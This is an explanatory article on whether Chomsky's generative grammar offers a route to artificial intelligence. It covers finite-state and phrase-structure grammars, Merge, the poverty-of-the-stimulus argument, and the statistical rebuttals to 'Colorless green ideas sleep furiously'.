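# Chomsky's generative grammar as a route to artificial intelligence

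## What generative grammar, rule-based AI and "true" AI mean

Generative grammar is an approach to linguistics that describes a language with a finite set of explicit rules that produce all of its sentences and nothing else. The American linguist Noam Chomsky founded it in the 1950s. Linguists and computer scientists have argued ever since about whether engineers can also use it to build an intelligent machine.

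To turn the statement "The man who is here is tall" into a question, English speakers say "Is the man who is here tall?" and never "Is the man who here is tall?" The example is Chomsky's, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* describes the simple rules that fail on sentences like it. Moving the first "is" to the front gives the ungrammatical question. Moving the second works here, but not for "The woman who is deciding who is hired is ready", where the third "is" has to move. A rule that works every time has to refer to phrases. It moves to the front whichever "is" follows the whole subject, however long the subject is.

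Suppose one program has that rule written into it. A toy version needs five lines, in which the arrow means "can consist of" and the upright bar means "or":

- Statement → NP *is* Pred
- Question → *is* NP Pred
- NP → *the* N | *the* N *who is* Pred
- Pred → *here* | *tall* | *ready*
- N → *man* | *woman*

NP stands for a noun phrase, here the subject, and Pred for whatever describes it. To form a question, the program identifies the words in the NP and puts "is" before them. This grammar produces 24 statements and 24 questions. Adding "*taller than* NP" to the Pred line makes both numbers infinite, because an NP can then contain a Pred that contains another NP, without limit. The grammar never produces "Is the man who here is tall?" because no line allows "the man who here" as a noun phrase.

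The other program started as a very large collection of numbers set more or less at random, with no rule about questions. Its makers ran text through it, and each time it predicted the next word, a procedure adjusted the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After enough training, the program continues "Is the man who is here" with "tall". Its makers never gave it a definition of a subject, but it may well handle "the woman in charge of hiring" correctly too.

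Chomsky regards the written rules, unlike the adjusted numbers, as at least a hypothesis about what speakers of English know. Born in 1928, he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1955 and, with *Syntactic Structures* (1957), began to shift linguistics from studying patterns in what people say to studying the knowledge that lets them say it. He had a severe stroke in June 2023, and his wife, Valeria Chomsky (2026), wrote in *Official Statement from Valeria Chomsky Regarding Jeffrey Epstein* that he can no longer speak or take part in public debate. His comments on language models therefore concern systems from early 2023 and before.

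### Written rules and adjusted numbers

The program with the five-line grammar is a rule-based, or symbolic, system. A person wrote its knowledge down as symbols and rules, so another person can read them and find the line responsible for a mistake. If the rules don't cover a sentence, the program produces nothing. Portelance and Jasbi (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, credit Chomsky's early mathematical work on grammars with preparing the way for rule-based machine translation and helping to start the symbolic AI of the mid-twentieth century.

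Statistical learning means setting a model's numerical parameters from data. The model's makers choose its type and how to adjust it, but they do not write out its behaviour. The simplest case is counting. If "the man is" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "tall" follows it 6 times, the estimated probability that "tall" comes next is 6/200, or 0.03. An n-gram model is a table of such counts for every run of *n* words. The technique was new to the study of language when Chomsky began his career.

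An n-gram model is one kind of language model, which is any system that assigns probabilities to strings of words. Most do it a word at a time and multiply:

P(the man is tall) = P(the) × P(man | the) × P(is | the man) × P(tall | the man is)

The vertical bar means "given that these words came before". After "Is the man who is here", for example, a model might give "tall" a probability of 5%, "ready" 3% and "is" 0.01% (these figures are invented). A speaker would say that "is" breaks a rule in that position. The model only assigns it a low probability, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret that number.

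Today's language models are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The network turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training tends to give similar lists to words used in similar ways. The network can therefore treat an unfamiliar string much as it treats familiar ones made of similar words. This is its main advantage over a plain table of counts, which has no entry for a string that never occurred in its text. Developers first train systems such as ChatGPT to predict text, then train them further, for instance on people's ratings of their answers.

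The definitions do not settle whether only one of the two programs has a grammar. Portelance and Jasbi point out that Chomsky originally defined a grammar as a "device" that generates the grammatical sentences of a language and no ungrammatical ones, without specifying what the device is made of. They argue that language models are such devices. On their account, the embeddings hold features that words share, the weights determine how those features combine, much as grammatical rules would, and the trained network as a whole corresponds to the grammar of one particular language. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network contains something like a grammar. By definition, though, the network's contents were learned in training rather than written by a linguist.

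"Top-down" and "bottom-up" name that difference in origin. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Walid Saba illustrates it with two robots that have to evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). The top-down robot applies definitions of addition and multiplication that its designers gave it. The bottom-up robot has processed many worked sums and, in Saba's account, answers by finding the most similar one in its memory. Saba concludes that it must fail on sums unlike those it has processed. That conclusion depends on the memory look-up, which Saba assumes but the term "bottom-up" does not imply. Training on examples can leave a network with remembered cases or with a procedure that also works on new ones.

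The top-down robot in Saba's example contains a theory of arithmetic, but so does a pocket calculator, which nobody considers a model of the mind. A top-down programme of the kind Chomsky's linguistics suggests is more ambitious, because it starts from a theory of the rules in human heads and builds those rules into the machine. If the theory is wrong, the machine may still be useful, but we lose the reason to expect it to think. Portelance and Jasbi describe mixed designs, in which the makers of a language model specify some grammatical categories in advance and leave the rest to training.

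### Three meanings of "true AI"

"True AI" is not a technical term, and people use it and similar terms, such as "real intelligence" and "strong AI", to mean at least three different things.

Some people use "true" AI to mean a machine that works as the human mind does. Portelance and Jasbi propose a "cognitive duck test" for this, named after the mechanical duck of the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, which took food from people's hands and seemed to digest it. A model duck is observationally adequate if nobody can tell it from a live one by watching it. It is descriptively adequate if it also has a duck's inner organs, and explanatorily adequate if it also develops them the way ducks do. The three grades come from Chomsky, who applied them to grammars in the 1960s.

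The difference matters for language because very different internal workings can produce the same words. "Pancakes or bacon and eggs" can mean that the eggs come only with the bacon or that they come with either dish. A program that adds each word to the one before can print this, but only a program that groups words into phrases has a separate structure for each meaning. Since the outputs are identical, anyone who wants to know whether a machine is like a mind has to examine its internal workings and how it learned. Portelance and Jasbi, for example, criticise large language models for needing orders of magnitude more data than a child.

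Others use "true" AI to mean a machine that understands things and can explain them. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) called explanation "the mark of true intelligence" in their *New York Times* essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. Their example is an apple held in the hand. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause and a claim about what would have happened without it, in this case that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. They also wrote that true intelligence must be capable of moral thinking.

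It is less clear how to tell whether a machine meets this standard. If it only has to give a sound explanation, one can test it with new questions. If it also has to reach the explanation in the right way, part of the test is again how it works internally. Chomsky and colleagues used both kinds of evidence. They reproduced a conversation in which ChatGPT would not take a side on whether it is moral to make Mars habitable, and they argued from the design of such programs that they can only describe and predict.

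In the technology industry, "true" AI most commonly means artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general ability at human level or above. Fortune (2022) described AGI as AI able to do most economically useful tasks as well as people or better. A machine can meet this definition whatever its internal workings, and one can test it by setting it the tasks. Chomsky and colleagues used the same term more ambitiously, for machines that surpass human brains in speed and memory, and also in insight, artistic creativity "and every other distinctively human faculty". Two people can therefore agree about what machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI is near, because they define it differently.

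An argument for true AI in one of these senses does not establish it in the others. A perfect working copy of an eight-year-old's mind would be true AI in the sense of likeness to the human mind, and it would understand a fair amount, but it would fail *Fortune*'s test. A machine that did every office job by methods no brain uses would pass that test, but psychologists would learn nothing about the mind from it. Language models learn from far more text than children do, which is a good reason to doubt that they learn as children do, but a poor reason to doubt that they can write a program or prove a theorem. Similarly, a long list of proved theorems is strong evidence of ability but weak evidence of a human-like mind.

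### The three claims

The case for generative grammar as a route to AI consists of three claims. People often make them together, but each needs its own support.

The innateness claim, which Chomsky has held for most of his career, is that human language rests on inborn rules. In his view, language grows in a child much as an organ does, and the speech the child hears settles only the details. He calls the inborn part Universal Grammar, and in his later work he has tried to reduce most of it to a single operation, Merge, which joins two items into one. Chomsky and colleagues described the result as a genetically installed "operating system" that lets a child build a grammar from very little data. Many linguists and philosophers reject this, some because they think it understates how much languages differ.

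Chomsky then argues that statistical learning falls short because it lacks this endowment. The scientific version of this claim is that programs trained on text explain nothing about how people acquire and use language. The engineering version is that such programs cannot become truly intelligent, however large they grow. Chomsky and colleagues asserted both, writing that the programs "differ profoundly from how humans reason and use language" and that real understanding "cannot" arrive while machine learning of the ChatGPT kind dominates AI. The Conversation summarized Chomsky's main complaint as that these systems are a dead end in the search for AGI. The scientific version could be right and the engineering version wrong, since a machine may acquire an ability differently from how a child does.

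The construction claim, that a machine given the right rules would be truly intelligent, comes mostly from people other than Chomsky. Chomsky and colleagues wrote only that the day when machines match the human mind "may come", and they did not say that building in a grammar would bring it. The technology company Oceanit states the claim most plainly. Its page *Noetic Mathematical Engine*, about a system it set out to build called NoME, describes a "linguistics-centered approach to strong artificial intelligence" and a design meant to think in a human style so that it can eventually function as an AGI. The description gives no argument that human-like thinking would lead to general ability. Elsewhere Oceanit offers the missing premise as a conjecture, that "general intelligence is a function of linguistic competence".

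Oceanit reports that it worked with Chomsky on the project for around five years. In a talk for the company, he described language and thought as fundamental features of the human capacity, but added that they were "of course, not all-inclusive". This does not imply that a machine with language would have the other human capacities.

Even together, the innateness and shortfall claims do not imply the construction claim. Inborn rules could be necessary for a human kind of intelligence and still be only a small part of it. The five-line grammar, for example, always forms the question "Is the man who is here tall?" correctly, but it cannot determine the answer.

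## How generative grammar works and why Chomsky holds it to be innate

Chomsky began with the mathematical problem of what kind of device could produce every sentence of English and no other string of words. He compared three candidates in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) and again in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Pullum (2011) points out in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures* that Chomsky made no proposal about an innate universal grammar in the 1950s. But the later argument for innateness relies on his early observation that many grammatical rules have to refer to phrases.

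### Finite-state grammars

A finite-state grammar is a machine that is always in one of a finite number of states and produces a word whenever it moves from one state to another. Chomsky's first example produces "the man comes" and "the men come". From its starting state it produces "the" and enters a second state. It can then produce "man", which leads to a state where the only possible next word is "comes", or "men", which leads to a state where the only possible next word is "come". If the second state also has a loop back to itself that produces "old", the machine can produce "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on, so a finite machine can produce infinitely many sentences. Its memory is still finite, because its current state is its only record of the words it has already produced.

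Some English constructions seem to need more memory than that. "If" pairs with a later "then", "either" pairs with a later "or", and between the two partners there is room for a whole sentence, which may contain another such pair:

> If either the man hit the ball or the ball hit the man, then the man took the ball.

The "or" has to come before the "then" because the pair that opened last has to close first. The sentence "if either if A then B or C then D", where A, B, C and D stand for simple sentences, combines the same two constructions in the same way, though hardly anyone could understand it at first hearing.

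A sentence can open with ten such words in a row. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways of choosing "if" or "either" ten times, and each requires its own sequence of "then" and "or" later on. A machine with 1,000 states must end up in the same state after at least two of these openings. It then allows the same endings after both, even though each opening requires a different one. A million states are too few for twenty opening words, which can be chosen in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Any finite number of states is too few for some depth of nesting, so Chomsky concluded that "English is not a finite state language".

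The reasoning is sound for an invented language in which every "if" must have its "then". Pullum objects that English is looser, since "if" can occur without "then" and "either" without "or", as in "If it rains, we leave" and "I don't like it either". He also objects that finding an infinite set of nested sentences within English does not prove that English as a whole is beyond a finite-state machine. For instance, the set of all strings of *a* and *b* includes every mirror-image string, such as *abba*, yet a machine with a single state can produce the full set. A valid proof would have to apply a finite-state filter to English and show that no finite-state machine can produce exactly the set of sentences that pass through. Pullum doubts that Chomsky ever had such a proof. The limits of finite-state machines are a theorem, but Chomsky did not prove that English exceeds them.

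Chomsky had another reason for rejecting finite-state grammars, which holds even if nesting is limited. A finite-state grammar would be possible if one stipulated that English sentences never nest more than five deep. But it would need separate states for each combination of open pairs, so it would repeat the same facts about "if" and "then" many times. Chomsky thought such a grammar too complex to be of much use or interest.

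### Phrase-structure grammars and transformations

A phrase-structure grammar avoids the memory problem because it introduces both partners of a pair at once. The one below is a shortened version of Chomsky's example in *Syntactic Structures*, with two extra lines for the nested pairs:

- Sentence → NP VP
- Sentence → *if* Sentence *then* Sentence
- Sentence → *either* Sentence *or* Sentence
- NP → *the* N
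- VP → Verb NP
- N → *man* | *ball*
- Verb → *hit* | *took*

VP stands for a verb phrase. To derive a sentence, one starts with the symbol "Sentence" and replaces one symbol at a time until only words are left:

| Result | Rule that produced it |
|---|---|
| Sentence | (starting symbol) |
| NP VP | Sentence → NP VP |
| the N VP | NP → *the* N |
| the man VP | N → *man* |
| the man Verb NP | VP → Verb NP |
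| the man hit NP | Verb → *hit* |
| the man hit the N | NP → *the* N |
| the man hit the ball | N → *ball* |

The derivation also divides the sentence into phrases. "Hit the ball" is a phrase because all of it comes from the symbol VP. "Man hit" is not, because no single symbol produces exactly those two words. Applying the same rules in a different order gives the same phrases. But if the rules can divide a string into phrases in two ways, the grammar predicts that the string is ambiguous. Chomsky's example is "They are flying planes", where "they" can refer to pilots or to specks on the horizon.

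Phrase-structure grammars can describe every language that finite-state grammars can, as well as some that finite-state grammars cannot. Chomsky extended this comparison into a ranking in *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959). Finite-state machines are at the bottom, two kinds of phrase-structure grammar are above them, and Turing machines, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, are at the top.

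Chomsky objected that phrase-structure rules for English become clumsy and hide obvious connections. "The man ate the food" and "The food was eaten by the man" are plainly related, but a phrase-structure grammar has to describe them separately. It also needs special restrictions to exclude strings such as "John is occurred". Chomsky did not show that English is too complex for phrase-structure rules, and in *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* (1956) he called that question open.

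Chomsky's solution was a third kind of grammar, which adds transformations. A transformation is a rule that turns one structure into another. The passive transformation looks like this, where Aux contains the tense and any auxiliary verbs:

NP₁ – Aux – V – NP₂ → NP₂ – Aux *be* *-en* – V – *by* NP₁

The passive transformation turns "the man – past – eat – the food" into "the food – past *be* *-en* – eat – by the man". Another rule then attaches each ending to the verb after it, so that "past" and "be" make "was", and "-en" and "eat" make "eaten". The grammar needs no separate rule to exclude "John is occurred", because "occur" takes no object and so there is no NP₂ to move to the front.

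The passive rule can apply only to a string of words that has been divided into phrases, because NP₁ might be "the man" or "the man who wrote the book that you told me about", and the rule moves either one whole. Chomsky later called this property structure dependence. The rule that forms questions such as "Is the man who is here tall?" is also structure-dependent.

### What speakers know and what they do

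*Syntactic Structures* presents a grammar as a theory of a set of sentences. David Lightfoot notes in his introduction to the second edition that the book contains nothing on grammars as mental systems. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky instead described a grammar as a theory of what a speaker knows. He called this knowledge "competence" and the actual use of language "performance". People hesitate, forget how a sentence started and change their minds halfway through, so a recording of their speech is only indirect evidence of what they know.

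The distinction matters most for sentences that follow the rules but are nearly impossible to understand, such as "The man who the boy who the students know saw is tired." It means that the students know the boy, the boy saw the man, and the man is tired. Chomsky regards such sentences as grammatical, because no rule forbids them, but unacceptable. The listener has to remember "the man" and "the boy" while waiting for their verbs, and this overloads memory.

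Chomsky's explanation that memory limits what speakers can do with their grammar makes a testable prediction. He had shown that a device with limited memory can process phrases that follow one another without limit, as in "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", but not phrases that nest inside one another without limit. People should therefore struggle more with deep nesting than with length, and he observed that they do. He also answers the objection that nobody nests "if" and "either" ten deep by saying that the limit comes from memory, and that a speaker with pencil and paper can go further.

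A generative grammar "generates" a sentence in the logician's sense, much as axioms generate a theorem, whether or not anyone goes through the steps. Pullum traces its rewriting rules to the logician Emil Post, who devised a more general form of them to formalise proofs. Chomsky warned that a generative grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". The derivation of "the man hit the ball" starts from the symbol "Sentence" and ends with the words, but nobody supposes that speakers plan a sentence in that order, and listeners have to start from the words. An engineer who wants a machine to speak or understand therefore has to add procedures that the grammar does not contain. Parsers built on such grammars are one attempt to supply them.

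### From many rules to Merge

Treating grammar as knowledge in the head made it hard to explain how children learn it. The early grammars contained many transformations, some of which were obligatory and some of which had to apply in a fixed order. Lightfoot asks how a child could discover that a rule is obligatory. A linguist can tell because skipping the rule produces sentences that sound wrong, but a child hears only the sentences people say and isn't told which others are ungrammatical.

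From the 1960s Chomsky and other linguists therefore replaced detailed rules with very general operations, roughly "move something", and put the restrictions into Universal Grammar, where no child has to learn them. In the 1990s Chomsky began the Minimalist Program, which tries to reduce the restrictions as well. What remains at the centre is Merge. Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, a paper Chomsky co-wrote, define it in its simplest form:

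Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

X and Y can be single words or the results of earlier Merges. The operation leaves both unchanged and puts them in no particular order. The phrase "what you wrote", as in "I read what you wrote", takes four steps:

1. Merge "wrote" with "what": {wrote, what}
2. Merge the result with "you": {you, {wrote, what}}
3. Merge that with Comp, a silent element that introduces the clause: {Comp, {you, {wrote, what}}}
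4. Merge that with "what", taken from inside it: {what, {Comp, {you, {wrote, what}}}}

Steps 1 to 3 combine separate items, which Berwick and colleagues call external Merge. Step 4 is internal Merge, because one of the two items is already part of the other. "What" now occurs twice. Speakers pronounce only the outer copy, but the inner one marks "what" as the thing written. Internal Merge replaces the older movement transformations, yet it is the same operation as external Merge. Berwick and colleagues argue that Merge includes the internal case by default, because a theorist would have to add a rule to exclude it.

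Only grouping matters in these sets, not order. {Bob, {saw, Al}} differs from {Al, {saw, Bob}} because a different name is grouped with the verb, but {saw, Al} and {Al, saw} are the same set. On this theory, word order arises only when a speaker turns the structure into a sequence of sounds or signs, a step Chomsky and his colleagues call externalisation.

The Strong Minimalist Thesis is Chomsky's hypothesis that language is little more than Merge plus general principles of efficient computation. Berwick and colleagues list four possible sources for the rest of a speaker's knowledge: inborn factors specific to language, inborn factors that are not, experience, and natural law. Their example of natural law is the physics that makes dividing cells round rather than brick-shaped, and they suggest that computational efficiency may work similarly. The smaller the part specific to language, the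 less biologists have to explain about how it evolved and how brains carry it out.

The thesis remains a research goal. To account for English questions, Berwick and colleagues had to add two principles to Merge: the auxiliary that moves is the one structurally closest to the front of the clause, and nothing can move out of a relative clause inside the subject. They suspect that such constraints may be inborn and specific to language, though they add that computational efficiency may play a role. If the constraints are inborn and specific to language, the part specific to language is larger than the thesis allows.

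Not all linguists accept that phrases and Merge are the right description. Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, argues that dependency grammar, which links words directly to one another, is a simpler way to represent how words combine. He also argues that the mental effort of linking distant words explains many facts about how people process sentences. A dependency grammar can also link "can" to "swim" and not to "fly" in "Can eagles that fly swim?", so evidence that speakers use structure does not by itself show that they use Merge.

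### Merge as algebra

Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick (2023), in *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge*, restated the theory in the language of Hopf algebras, which mathematicians and physicists use for structures that they can both combine and take apart. They expanded the work into a book in 2025. Each nested set becomes a tree with two branches at every fork, and the trees under construction at a given moment form a workspace. Merge turns one workspace into another:

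𝔐 = ⊔ ∘ (B ⊗ id) ∘ δ ∘ Δ

The operations in the formula apply from right to left. Suppose the workspace holds "you" and {wrote, what}. The operation Δ, called a coproduct, lists every way of taking pieces out of the workspace and pairs the pieces with the remainder. Next, δ keeps only the entry in which the pieces are "you" and {wrote, what}. B joins them under a new root, which gives {you, {wrote, what}}, and "id" leaves the remainder unchanged. Finally, ⊔ puts the new tree back beside the remainder, which is empty here.

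One benefit is that questions about Merge can be answered by proof. Marcolli and colleagues show, for example, that an operation joining three or more items at a time would miss some structures that Merge builds and produce others that Merge does not. It is easy to check that some structures would be missed, because an operation that always joins three items can build objects with three, five or seven words, but never two.

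They also make a larger claim, that Merge has the same mathematical structure as recursive processes in quantum physics. Bekki (2026), in *Does Merge Form a Hopf Algebra?*, disputes the premise that Merge forms a Hopf algebra. A Hopf algebra has a coproduct, an operation that splits an object in two, and this coproduct must be coassociative. That means splitting the extracted part again gives the same list of three-way splits as splitting the remainder. Bekki shows that the coproduct in the definition of Merge is not coassociative. Another coproduct in the 2025 book is coassociative once it has an extra rule for labels and a new way of measuring the size of trees.

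A harder problem is that Merge, as defined here, loses information needed for meaning. In "what you wrote", a listener has to recover what stood after "wrote" and connect it with the right phrase higher in the structure. The set notation keeps a full copy after "wrote", but the coproduct in the definition of Merge deletes it. Bekki examined five coproducts and found that none preserves everything needed for interpretation. Bekki also notes that similar algebras appear in fields as remote as numerical integration, so sharing an algebra with physics does not by itself imply a shared principle.

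By design, the formula also leaves open which two items to merge. Bekki points out that this choice comes from outside the formalism, so a program that implemented the algebra perfectly would still need some other way to decide what to say.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's main argument that grammar is innate compares what speakers know with the evidence they had to learn it from. In *Aspects*, he described children's evidence as limited and full of errors, and found it striking that they still arrive at such similar grammars, whatever their intelligence or motivation. He later called this reasoning "the argument from poverty of the stimulus". Pullum and Scholz (2002) complain that he left the phrase undefined and that others quickly adopted it anyway.

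Take the question "Can eagles that fly swim?" Two different statements could lie behind it:

- Eagles that fly can swim.
- Eagles that can fly swim.

"Eagles that fly can swim" and "Eagles that can fly swim" are both good English, and moving "can" to the front of either produces the same string of words, "Can eagles that fly swim?" Yet speakers understand this question only as asking about the ability to swim. It never means "Do eagles that can fly swim?", although that is a sensible thing to ask. Berwick and colleagues, who use the same example with "eat", stress that this missing meaning is what needs explaining. A learner could produce all the right strings of words and still wrongly accept that meaning.

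Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. English speakers know that "can" goes with "swim" in this question and cannot go with "fly".
2. Simple questions such as "Can eagles fly?" fit a rule about phrases, but they also fit many rules about the positions of words.
3. Children hear too little that would rule out the rules about word positions.
4. Children nevertheless settle on the rule about phrases.
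5. A learner with no prior bias towards rules about phrases would not reliably settle on one from what children hear.
6. So children have such a bias before they learn their language.
7. The bias does not come from abilities that people also use outside language.
8. So it belongs to an inborn endowment for language, that is, to Universal Grammar.

Premise 2 is a matter of logic, because no finite set of examples excludes every rival rule. Moving the first auxiliary in "Eagles can fly" gives "Can eagles fly?", and so does moving the auxiliary after the whole subject. Knowlton (2023), in *The poverty of the stimulus in the animal kingdom (humans included)*, adds a less plausible rival, which moves the first prime-numbered auxiliary. "Can" is the second word and two is a prime number, so this rule also fits if "prime-numbered" refers to word position. Any learner, human or machine, must therefore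 favour some generalisations over others, and the dispute is about where that preference comes from and how specific it is.

The other premises are empirical. Speakers' judgements are strong evidence for premise 1. Berwick and colleagues offer the question "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" Speakers can only hear it as about a hiker who lost and "was kept walking", although a hiker who was lost would make more sense. Chomsky later found a case in which nothing moves. *a cute example* (2013), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, discusses his sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim". "Instinctively" goes with "swim", although "fly" is nearer. The word order would be the same on either reading, so counting which words occur together cannot by itself distinguish them.

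Premise 3 concerns the speech children hear, and much of the argument depends on it. Pearl (2021) describes poverty of the stimulus as essentially a claim about the data available to children. Researchers can check premise 3 against recordings of that speech, and premise 4 by testing children. Premise 5 is about learners in general, so a single artificial learner that succeeded on the same data without the bias would refute it. Linguists and computer scientists have tried all these tests.

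Biologists can study arguments of this form more rigorously in animals, because they can control what the animals experience. Berwick and colleagues describe an experiment with young honeybees that had flown for food only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first cloudy morning, the bees still found the food and danced to show their hive mates the correct direction relative to the hidden sun. They had never seen the morning sun, so they must have contributed something beyond what they had seen. The experimenters knew exactly what the bees had seen because they had restricted it. Nobody can ethically restrict a child's experience in this way, so premise 3 will always depend on samples of what children hear.

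The step from 6 to 8 is the easiest to overlook. An inborn preference for hierarchical patterns might also serve vision, planning or music, in which case children would have a bias but no special endowment for grammar. Berwick and colleagues accept this distinction and argue for a contribution specific to language. They explain structure dependence through Merge. If syntax builds unordered sets, it has no "leftmost auxiliary", so a child could not form the wrong rule that refers to it. The explanation is neat, but it assumes that word order plays no part in syntax, which is itself a claim of the theory.

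### From language to thought

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion applies only to grammar. In *Aspects*, Chomsky treated language as one of several faculties of the mind. He predicted that no human language could form questions by reversing a sentence's word order or by swapping its odd- and even-numbered words, but said people might master such a system as a puzzle, using other abilities. On his account, then, some problem-solving lies outside the language faculty.

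Chomsky placed his argument in the tradition of philosophers such as Descartes and Leibniz, who held that the mind supplies the general form of its knowledge, in arithmetic and geometry for example, and that experience only brings it out. He regarded language as a particularly informative case of this. To extend the conclusion to reasoning about numbers or causes, one would have to establish, for each, what people know, what they had to learn it from, and why a general learner could not have managed, none of which the example of the eagles does.

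In later work Chomsky tied language more closely to thought, describing it as primarily an instrument of thought and secondarily a means of communication. If this is right, Merge lets people form an unlimited number of structured thoughts, and a theory of grammar is also part of a theory of thinking. It would still not explain where the concepts in those thoughts come from, or how people decide which thoughts are true. The bees illustrate how narrow an inborn ability can be. They can fill in the rest of the sun's path after seeing it on only a few afternoons, but the experiment shows only that they can navigate by it.

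## Chomsky's objections to statistical learning

Chomsky has always argued both for an inborn grammar and against learning language from patterns alone. His targets changed over the decades, from tables of word counts to behaviourist psychology to ChatGPT. He sometimes argued that statistical models are bad science, and sometimes that they cannot do certain things. Only the second objection would give engineers a reason to look for another route to AI.

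### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. He assumed that no English speaker had ever encountered either string, or any part of one, so a statistical model would have to rule out both as equally "remote" from English. He concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "probable". In 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless".

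The argument holds against a model that uses raw counts. If "green ideas" never occurs in the text, the model gives "ideas" a probability of 0 after "green", so the product for the whole sentence is also 0. The reversed string gets 0 as well. But as Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory*, a model doesn't have to use raw counts. Statisticians reserve some probability for unseen events, a technique called smoothing. The crudest way is to add 1 to every count. If "green" occurs 1,000 times, never before "ideas", and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the estimate for "ideas" after "green" rises from 0 to 1/11,000. A better method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, appeared in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

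Smoothing alone would not answer Chomsky, though. If none of the word pairs in either string had ever occurred, adding 1 would make the two strings about equally improbable. Pereira's model therefore also groups words into classes. The probability that word *y* follows word *x* is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x)

where the sum runs over 16 classes, *c*. Nobody labels the classes. A training procedure starts from a guess, works out how likely each class is to lie behind each pair of words in the text, adjusts the probabilities to match and repeats. Suppose "green" leads half the time to a class that also follows "new" and "good", and that this class produces "ideas" once in a thousand times. Then "ideas" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.0005, after "green", even if the pair never occurred. (These figures are invented.) "Green" after "ideas" gets much less, because words like "ideas"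 seldom lead to words like "green". The classes also make the model smaller. For 10,000 words, a full table of pairs needs 100 million numbers, and Pereira's design needs about 320,000.

Pereira trained the model on newspaper text. It made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal.

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, repeated the test in his reply to Chomsky, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He used books from 1800 to 1954, which could not contain Chomsky's sentence, and a cruder model with add-one smoothing and no classes. The original still came out about 10,000 times as probable. A model without classes can separate the strings only if some of their parts occur in the text, and Norvig found that every pair of neighbouring words had in fact appeared in print.

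So Chomsky was wrong that any statistical model must treat the two strings alike. This doesn't make grammaticality the same as probability, since a long grammatical sentence is usually less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Norvig thinks grammaticality comes in degrees. Dictionaries list "quake" as taking no object, but somebody wrote "It quaked her bowels." A yes-or-no grammar must either reject this sentence as an error or allow it along with many sentences that nobody would accept. A probabilistic grammar can give "quake" a low probability of taking an object.

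Lau, Clark and Lappin developed this idea in 2017, proposing that a theory of grammar could be based on the probabilities of word strings. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues replied in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018) that the proposed models fail to capture some syntactic phenomena. They concluded that anyone who offers these models as rivals to existing theories must either accept this shortcoming or improve the models.

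People do not seem to rely on counts of word pairs either. In *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) had volunteers learn an artificial grammar from examples. The volunteers then recognised grammatical sequences made of pairs that had never occurred in those examples. This is evidence against the simplest statistical account of human learning, but not against a model like Pereira's, which gives some unseen pairs a reasonable probability.

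Chomsky's point about limited memory was a stronger argument against the models of the 1950s. Norvig illustrates it with "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment". A model that looks back only a fixed number of words loses sight of "she" once there are enough "evers", and can no longer choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles". Norvig accepts this, but replies that the fault lies in the chain of words and has nothing to do with probability. One can attach probabilities to phrase-structure rules instead. Take the small grammar that produced "the man hit the ball", and suppose that 90% of sentences consist of a plain NP and VP and that both nouns and both verbs are equally common. The probability of the sentence is then the product of the choices that produced it:

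0.9 × 0.5 (*man*) × 0.5 (*hit*) × 0.5 (*ball*) = 0.1125

Such a grammar has all the phrases of Chomsky's version. Norvig adds that strict rules are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Probabilistic models as a class therefore cannot be weaker than strict ones. A valid complaint about them would have to be that they can describe too much, which Chomsky eventually argued as well.

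### The review of Skinner

In 1959 Chomsky reviewed *Verbal Behavior*, in which the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech on behaviourist principles. Behaviourists explained what an animal does by its history of stimuli, responses and rewards, without describing anything inside the animal. Chomsky argued that these terms have a clear meaning when a rat presses a bar for food but lose it when a person talks. For Skinner, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some property of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person might equally have said "Tilted" or "Clashes with the wallpaper". Skinner would then have to name a different property as the stimulus, which he could do only after hearing the remark. Such an explanation predicts nothing and leaves out what the speaker knows.

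Chomsky later saw the same mistake in AI. Katz (2012) writes in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview for *The Atlantic*, that Skinner's approach is easy to restate as statistics because it predicts the future from the past. According to Katz, Chomsky regarded the statistical AI of the time as a form of behaviourism that used better computers.

Pereira concedes that early empiricists made themselves easy to criticise by giving the speaker's internal state so little importance. But whatever a statistical learner has stored from experience is an internal state. Two learners might hear the same sentences, one keeping track of pairs of words and the other of longer runs. They would predict different next words, so their behaviour would be evidence about what each had stored. Pereira's 16 classes are also part of an internal state, since they appear nowhere in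 the text, and a trained neural network has a great deal of internal state to study. The review of Skinner therefore counts against anyone who describes only inputs and outputs, but not against statistical learning in general.

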